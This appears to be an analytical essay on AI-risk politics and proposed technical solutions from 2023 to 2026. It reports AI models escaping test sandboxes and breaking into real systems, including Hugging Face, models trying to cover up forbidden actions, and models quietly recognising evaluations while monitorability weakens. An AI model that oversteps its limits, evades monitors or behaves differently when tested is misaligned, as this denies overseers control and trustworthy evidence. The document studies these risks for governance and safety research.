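The 2025 edition describes a wide range of expert opinion on loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition has more experimental evidence to draw on but still reports wide disagreement. Neither edition averages the opinions or identifies the most convincing one. This is honest, but it means a minister can find support in the report for almost any view of the problem's urgency.

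Both editions describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for firm evidence may find it is too late to act. The dilemma would remain even if every minister were worried. It would be less severe if researchers had an agreed test of safety, because a government could then require companies to pass it without first settling how likely a disaster is.

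### Paris and New Delhi

France called its summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the change of name as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards AI adoption. The closing statement, reproduced on The Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) page, presents AI as "a major paradigm shift" for citizens and societies. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, lists the statement's main concerns as sustainability, human rights, inclusion and especially the future of work. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

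US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he would speak about AI opportunity and that AI safety had been the theme of an earlier conference, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reports that the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement, while China signed it.

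The statement contained so little about severe risks that refusing to sign it did not amount to dismissing them. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the British government cited national security and "global governance" as its reasons. A government that wanted stronger language on security could have refused on those grounds. The Oxford institute was more sceptical and attributed the refusal to Britain's wish to stay close to the United States and its preference for less precautionary rules than the EU's.

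Vance's speech is better evidence. He objected to the cost of regulation for the industry. He did not argue that governments should wait until somebody knew how to set thresholds, although nobody yet did. A well-tested threshold would not have answered his objection and might have strengthened it, because a rule that works also restricts what companies can do. Research on AI safety had grown between the Seoul and Paris summits. The main changes were in the American government and in how much other governments wanted their own AI industries.

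India called the fourth summit the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. The United States returned as a signatory, but the declaration was voluntary and would hardly have constrained it. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of concern about catastrophe, since the text that was easiest to sign contained the fewest commitments.

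### Institutes, budgets and laws

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation, although the centre kept the job of testing models for national security risks.

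Britain's institute kept catastrophic misuse near the top of its list after the renaming, and the subjects it dropped were mostly present harms. The word "safety" had become a political liability, but some of the work continued under another label, so the new names do not prove that both governments had lost interest in AI risk. The American change went further, because adding "innovation" to the centre's title gave it a second purpose that can conflict with the first.

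The British and American institutes had very different budgets from the start. Britain gave the task force that became its institute an initial £100 million, while Congress allowed the American institute about $10 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to the field that year. An institute with $10 million to test the products of the world's richest companies has to rely heavily on their goodwill. The US government spent little even though it had a proposal, a working institution and a British example to copy.

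Counts of political attention to AI rose throughout the period. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found 1,889 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings across 75 countries in 2024, up 21% from 1,557 in 2023. American states passed 131 laws related to AI in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. But the first count includes any mention of AI, such as a call for data-centre subsidies, and many of the state laws concern deepfakes. Mentions of AI could therefore keep rising while mentions of catastrophe fell, and the texts of the Seoul and Paris summits suggest that diplomats did mention catastrophe less.

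In two American cases, politicians had proposals to choose from and judged them by their drawbacks, so a lack of proposals was not the obstacle. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom did not oppose every such law, and he signed the milder Senate Bill 53 a year later.

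### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

From the start, some critics wanted governments to spend less time on catastrophic risks. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI companies use frightening scenarios to misdirect regulators. Meanwhile, they say, AI systems contribute to discrimination in housing and health care, and companies use them to cut workers' pay. They dismiss the voluntary promises that companies made to Biden in 2023 as toothless. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise responded to Hinton by asking people to focus on today's problems and to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science".

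The critics argue that extinction is too speculative to deserve attention. They also argue that attention is limited, so any attention given to extinction comes at the expense of people already suffering harm. The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies mainly to the first claim. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He takes a rough limit from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Since AI might endanger everyone rather than one planeload, he thinks the acceptable risk should be no higher.

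The median AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is 500,000 times Price's limit. The estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be too high by that factor for the risk to be small enough to ignore. Price's rule is therefore a strong argument for giving the risk some attention. It doesn't help a regulator divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and an injustice that is certain, which is the subject of the critics' second claim.

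His main example, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, also shows that people can reject a simple remedy that would have worked. The day before the explosion, engineers warned that the shuttle's rubber seals might fail in the cold and recommended delaying the launch. NASA officials objected to the delay, the engineers' managers overruled them, and seven people died.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned each participant to read five headlines with short introductions about one topic (AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits) or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten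 real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If attention worked as the critics feared, ratings of immediate harms should have dropped.

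| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After that correction, only the +0.18 was clearly significant, and it is in the opposite direction to a distraction effect. The −0.42 is consistent with distraction but narrowly missed the usual cut-off, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. The p-value reported for that experiment implies that the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, so any drop in that sample was small. Participants in every group also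 rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people dismiss bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the critics' complaint, which concerns regulators, journalists and funders. Participants could give both kinds of harm a high rating, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the outcomes, but their test of distraction uses the separate ratings. They also measured opinions immediately after participants read five headlines, while the critics were worried about years of coverage.

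Government actions in those years only partly support the critics. The Bletchley signatories called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" but built their joint agenda around frontier AI. The EU, however, adopted its AI Act in 2024, when talk of extinction was near its height, and much of that law deals with present uses of AI such as hiring and policing. When the Paris summit turned away from catastrophic risk, its closing statement gave some more room to the future of work and human rights, as the critics would have predicted. But the US government, which had moved furthest from safety, also complained most loudly about Europe's rules on present harms. A more direct test would compare how much hearing time and enforcement money legislators gave to each kind of harm before and after May 2023.

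## 2023–2026: What would count as a solution, and how far present methods go

Neither the 2023 pause letter nor the ministers' statement at Seoul contained a test of whether a system is safe enough. Researchers have defended at least six ideas of what would count as a solution, and evidence that satisfies supporters of one may mean little to supporters of another.

| What would count | Test | Main objection |
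|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A computer checks a proof that the system meets a written specification | Somebody has to write the specification |
| Full understanding | People can predict the system's behaviour from its inner workings | Models may be too complicated |
| Safety case | Reviewers accept an argument based on tests and monitoring | Systems may behave differently during tests |
| AI that does alignment research | Its methods turn out to work | People must rely on a system that nobody has yet aligned |
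| Layered defences and institutions | Harm stays at a level society accepts | The layers may all fail at once |
| Not building such systems | Inspectors can confirm that nobody is building them | It gives up the benefits, and countries may refuse |

### Proof that a system meets a specification

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set the most demanding technical standard. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro are among the 17 authors. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that has three parts:

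- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that produces a proof, or a reliable bound on the chance of failure, showing how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of their near-term examples is a DNA synthesiser (a machine that makes DNA to order) that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The world model would describe how the machine turns an order into DNA, and the specification would list what it must never make. The verifier would show that no order produces anything on the list.

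Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't give this much assurance, because testers may miss the dangerous case. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

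People can also rely on a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so an untrusted AI system could do the search.

The guarantee, however, depends on how accurate the world model is. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system proven safe for *n* steps is then actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is correct.

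A critic may object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a system needs to understand only one way of causing harm to carry it out, while a safety guarantee requires a model that covers all of them.

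Writing the specification is even harder, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a specification might say that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. But whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what harm is. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to find out what it believes, which is the problem of the diamond in the vault. A simpler rule, such as a list of banned topics, may work until a capable system finds harmful advice outside those topics.

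Dalrymple and colleagues say that the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set through collective deliberation, so part of their technical standard is a political task that no verifier can do.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound formal system for verifying safety has a limit that more computing power cannot remove. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title. These results rule out a verifier that approves every safe program and no unsafe one. Engineers can still build only programs that come with a proof of safety, which would exclude some safe programs but never let an unsafe one through.

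Proofs still cover only small parts of AI systems. *Affirmative safety* (2024) found few formal guarantees of safety for frontier AI. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system, and some of what it has learned may be impossible to write as checkable code. Similarly, a physicist can write down a formula for steering a rocket but not the method by which she recognises her mother. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), world models that a computer can formally check are still a vision for future research. Proofs about ordinary software are advancing faster. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a report that language models are making such proofs feasible at a much larger scale.

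### Understanding how a model works

Finding out what a chatbot "believes" would mean reading its internal activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have tried to do this since well before 2023. They originally hoped to work backwards from a trained model to a readable account of its computations, as a programmer might recover the source code of a finished program. With a complete account, people might predict how a model would behave in untested situations, and perhaps what would go wrong in models not yet built.

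Two of the leading teams have since adopted more modest aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was now focusing on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

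Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, but most of his reasons concern how urgently other people now need the team's help. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and someone has to find out why AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team's change in priorities therefore shows more about how little time it thinks it has than about whether full understanding is possible. A shortage of time can draw researchers away from the deepest problems even when they have an idea how to approach them.

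One nearer-term tool turns a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two programs together. The first describes a snapshot of the model's activity, which is a long list of numbers, in ordinary language. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. The pair scores higher the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, so the description has to carry information about what the model is computing.

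Anthropic used this tool to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so. The tool's training rewards descriptions for being useful but does not directly reward them for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products, though they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

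Some researchers still pursue the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread their early evidence. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks represent unrelated ideas in the same neurons. Cammarata blames weak tools and the faulty design of early models. In a later version of one early image model, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, and he says people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

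He calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds, full understanding is much closer than the two teams feared. In a LessWrong reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalled that the field originally wanted to anticipate bad behaviour outside the training data. Knowing what most neurons do on familiar text falls far short of that, because someone can know what each part of a system does and still not predict how the whole will behave.

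### Safety cases built on tests and monitoring

A developer who can neither prove that a model is safe nor fully explain it can still argue from evidence in a safety case. Six industries in Britain already use the method, according to *Safety Cases* (2024), which groups the possible arguments about AI into four kinds:

1. The system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. It is capable, but controls around it would prevent one.
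3. Controls might fail, but the system would behave well anyway.
4. Trustworthy AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working once a model becomes capable enough. The developer must then show that the controls work or that the model behaves reliably, and both are much harder to measure than ability.

OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

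Seven weeks later, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It trains its most capable models without live internet access, can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and has introduced safety cases. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. These practices are a change in behaviour, but they do not establish how good a safety case has to be.

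Huw Price took from aviation a limit of fewer than one catastrophe in 10 million uses. To show with 95% confidence that an AI system meets this limit, a developer relying on tests alone would need about 30 million trials without a catastrophe, assuming that each use is independent and the tests resemble real use. A system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through that many. Aircraft makers avoid needing so many trials by testing parts separately and using physics to combine the results. Nobody has an equally good theory of how to combine tests of an AI model.

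It is even harder to make the tests resemble real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of the institute's test runs, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. But when such a model does well, its suspicion may be the reason, and running the same test 30 million times would not settle whether it is.

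The other 4% of runs might reveal misbehavior. If a model misbehaves whenever it does not suspect a test, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, so a clean record would be quite reassuring. But this assumes that the model suspected nothing in those 4% of runs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model can suspect a test without writing so.

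Monitoring a system in use might make up for weak tests. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them.

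By December, AISI had evidence that this was happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. "Alignment is not solved," it wrote, and developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

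A developer can preserve this kind of evidence only by prioritising it when designing a model. In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. The more capable design will sometimes be less readable, so a company that chooses the readable one could fall behind its rivals.

### AI systems that do the alignment research

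OpenAI hoped to use AI to find the missing methods. In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, the company announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a very large scale.

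The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams. Leike wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20%.

OpenAI ended the team before anyone could find out whether the plan would work, so the episode is poor evidence about automated alignment research, but better evidence about how seriously the company took AI risk. OpenAI had stated an unusually definite goal, budget and deadline (four years, ending in July 2027), and the people in charge said they did not receive the promised resources.

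The main objection to the plan is that it is circular. People want help from AI because they don't know how to align very capable systems, but they can rely on that help only if the helper is aligned or they can at least check its work. Leike and Sutskever wanted to start with a system no more capable than a human researcher, because people would have some chance of judging the system's work.

Human review may be the weak point even if an automated researcher is honest. If the researcher proposes 100 alignment methods, ten of which would work, and reviewers judge each one correctly 90% of the time, they will accept nine of the ten good methods and nine of the 90 bad ones. Half of the methods they accept will not work. That share would be the same if the researcher proposed a million methods of the same quality, so faster research helps much less than more accurate review.

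AI systems already do some of this work. In a benchmark that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents that could read the model's internal activity as text did better than those that could not. The researchers knew the right answer because they had created the fault, but an automated researcher examining a new frontier model would have no known answer to check its findings against.

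### Managing the risk without a single solution

Some people think it is a mistake to look for a single solution. Nobody has solved burglary or fire, but locks, alarms, police, fire brigades and insurance keep the losses tolerable for most people. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and others who consider AI a normal, if powerful, technology would manage its risks in much the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from the established practice of identifying, analysing and reducing risks, at several levels and for many kinds of harm.

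AI companies also rely on layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking them so that one can catch what another misses. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous event in ten and their failures are independent, only one event in a thousand gets past all three. But if half of the events that any one safeguard misses also get past the other two, one in 20 gets past all three, which is 50 times as many. An AI monitor built much like the system it watches may well share that system's blind spots.

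The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed how layers of protection can fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during a cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. People could still stop the models, investigate and change the controls, which is how the layered approach is supposed to work.

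OpenAI now asks governments for common rules on transparency, public bodies that test models before release, and measures to slow frontier AI development when safety falls behind. It does not want "perfect" to become "the enemy of good". Most of these measures count as solutions in Kingdon's sense because officials could adopt them now.

The approach is probably right for frequent harms that people can recover from, because institutions can learn from each one. They could not learn from a permanent loss of control. But a technical solution would still need institutions, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, technical solutions are not enough unless people everywhere adopt them.

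### Not building such systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject all five approaches for superintelligence, at least for now. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which got a mixed reception, they argue that developers train modern AI systems without understanding the result, and so cannot choose what a system will end up pursuing. They want an international agreement to stop work on superintelligence.

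Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that people could solve the problem even if they had the repeated attempts that Yudkowsky says they won't get. He collected arguments about the limits of understanding, predicting and controlling AI in a 2023 survey of impossibility results and developed them in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He thinks developers should not build such systems unless they can show that people can control them.

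Yampolskiy's conclusion does not follow from the mathematics alone. A theorem that no method can certify every program does not show that every powerful AI system is dangerous, and people accept air travel without proof that each flight will land safely. His better argument, much like Price's, is that the stakes are too high for the usual tolerance of error. Someone who accepts that argument may still prefer a safety case with a very high standard to a permanent ban.

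This standard has the clearest test of the six. Inspectors could count specialised chips and measure data centres' electricity use without understanding what happens inside a model. Agreement would be difficult because each country would have to give up benefits and believe that its rivals were doing the same. As of late 2026, no such international ban exists, and the leading companies are still training more capable models.

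### Where researchers would spend the next $10 million

These disagreements matter to a funder who has to choose between projects. For O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, 53 researchers rated parts of a list of 105 technical research areas. They used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage.
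- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, got 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, for a score of 19.70. Multiplying the averages favours areas that do well on both. An area with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10, while one with 4 for each gets 16. This is close to Hamming's view that a problem without a reasonable attack is not an important one.

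Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both measures. Few would share Andrew Ng's 2015 complaint that he didn't know how to work productively on the danger. But O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in these areas, and researchers have reasons to think their own subject deserves $10 million. Only about a tenth of the 515 people they invited took part.

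The ranking is shaky because one person's rating could change it. Tests of whether AI models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second with a score of 20.22, based on three ratings for each measure. If one person had rated the tests' importance two points lower, the score would have been about 17.3, below every other area in the top five.

The experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with a grant of this size. Two of them were understanding models' mechanisms and eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the vault. So they considered some of the work closest to a real solution important but a poor use of a small grant. This is the most direct evidence in this period that a problem's difficulty can deter funding even when people take the problem seriously. It applies only to small grants, however. Coefficient Giving's $160 million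 for a new alignment organisation is 16 times the sum the experts were asked about, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the eight areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

### Mathematics has a test that alignment lacks

In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Readers can be confident that the proof is right without knowing whether the AI system was honest or how it found the proof.

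The check works because people had already agreed on how to state the conjecture, but there is no such agreement on how to state that a system is aligned. Carlsmith's definition, which requires people to get the main benefits of superintelligence without losing control, is clear enough to debate. But Lean could not check a proof that a system meets it until somebody had defined benefit, control and the world in which the system acts.

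Narrower statements can be exact. For instance, a computer could check a proof that a program never writes to files outside one folder. If the program is an email assistant that writes a cruel or fraudulent letter and saves it in the right folder, the proof is still valid, because it covers only where the program writes files.

The results in mathematics make proof a more realistic way to establish safety than it was in 2024. That year, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal proofs about even fairly simple software required a great deal of expert labour, and they hoped AI would take over much of it. AI can now find proofs that experts could not. The specification and the world model have become the main obstacles.

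AI may also improve faster at tasks whose results can be checked automatically, since a system can try millions of proofs and keep those that pass. Alignment research would then fall behind unless researchers turned more of it into checkable problems. They would have to choose those problems well, or Yudkowsky's complaint about easy, publishable work would apply to them too.

None of this shows that alignment is impossible, or even harder than the Unique Games Conjecture. Many useful kinds of safety were achieved without a theorem. Engineers made flying safe through tests, theory, crash investigations and rules, without proving that an aircraft is safe in every respect. AI's success in mathematics also doesn't show that it will soon solve alignment, because a system that is very good at proving statements may be no help in deciding which statement people want.

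Mathematicians worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for more than twenty years without knowing whether it was true. They could tell when a partial result was correct, build on it and get credit for it. They also had the advantage that a failed proof hurts nobody.

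## 2025–2026: Warnings from inside AI companies and the public response

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that superintelligence will kill everyone if people build it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, a condition the title leaves out. Their argument therefore assumes that the technical solution is still missing, and a reader who expects much better techniques in time can reject the conclusion without disputing what they say about today's methods. The book became a New York Times bestseller, as Nick Bostrom's had in 2014, but reviewers were divided, and some thought Yudkowsky and Soares were far too sure of themselves.

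In October the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The ban had no end date, unlike the six-month pause FLI had called for in 2023. Lifting it would require scientists to agree that a system was safe, and they have no agreed test for that.

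Many Americans already favoured caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. FLI campaigns for such measures, so its poll deserves some suspicion. But *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) described a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

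### A talk at Harvard

Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026 in a talk of about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from academics and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

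Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times and could be matched. They chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

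That makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 a higher one and six a lower one. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
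| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most and also became more confident in them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but in such a small group this could easily be chance. People who had read a lot about the subject had probably heard most of the arguments before.

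These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up survey weeks later. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to Soares, who co-wrote the study and plainly wanted them to. The results are decent evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of willing newcomers, at least immediately afterwards. They do not show how people react to a warning without a remedy, because Soares proposes an international ban.

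### Employees ask for a brake

In a June 2026 blog post, Anthropic argued that people should be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI work so that society and alignment research could keep up. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, told CNN that his situation was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to PBS.

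At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that AI systems doing AI research would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

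The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, three of the six researchers who had written about the cleaning robot in 2016. They wanted a way to slow the field down, but Fortune (2026) noted that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

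Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Like the 2015 and 2023 statements, the joint statement was worded loosely enough that both Gao and someone who only wanted to keep an option open could sign it.

The tools it asked for are also a missing technical solution, though probably an easier one than alignment. To enforce an agreed pace, inspectors would need to know whether a rival's computers were serving customers or training a new model, which they could find out without knowing the model's goals. Critics responded quickly. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed their accusations of virtue signalling and naivety about China, and their complaint that the industry was asking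 Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a thread on X, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives spoke more mildly to the press than in private.

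The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a less careful competitor to overtake them if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

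Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reported that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about systems that improve themselves. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

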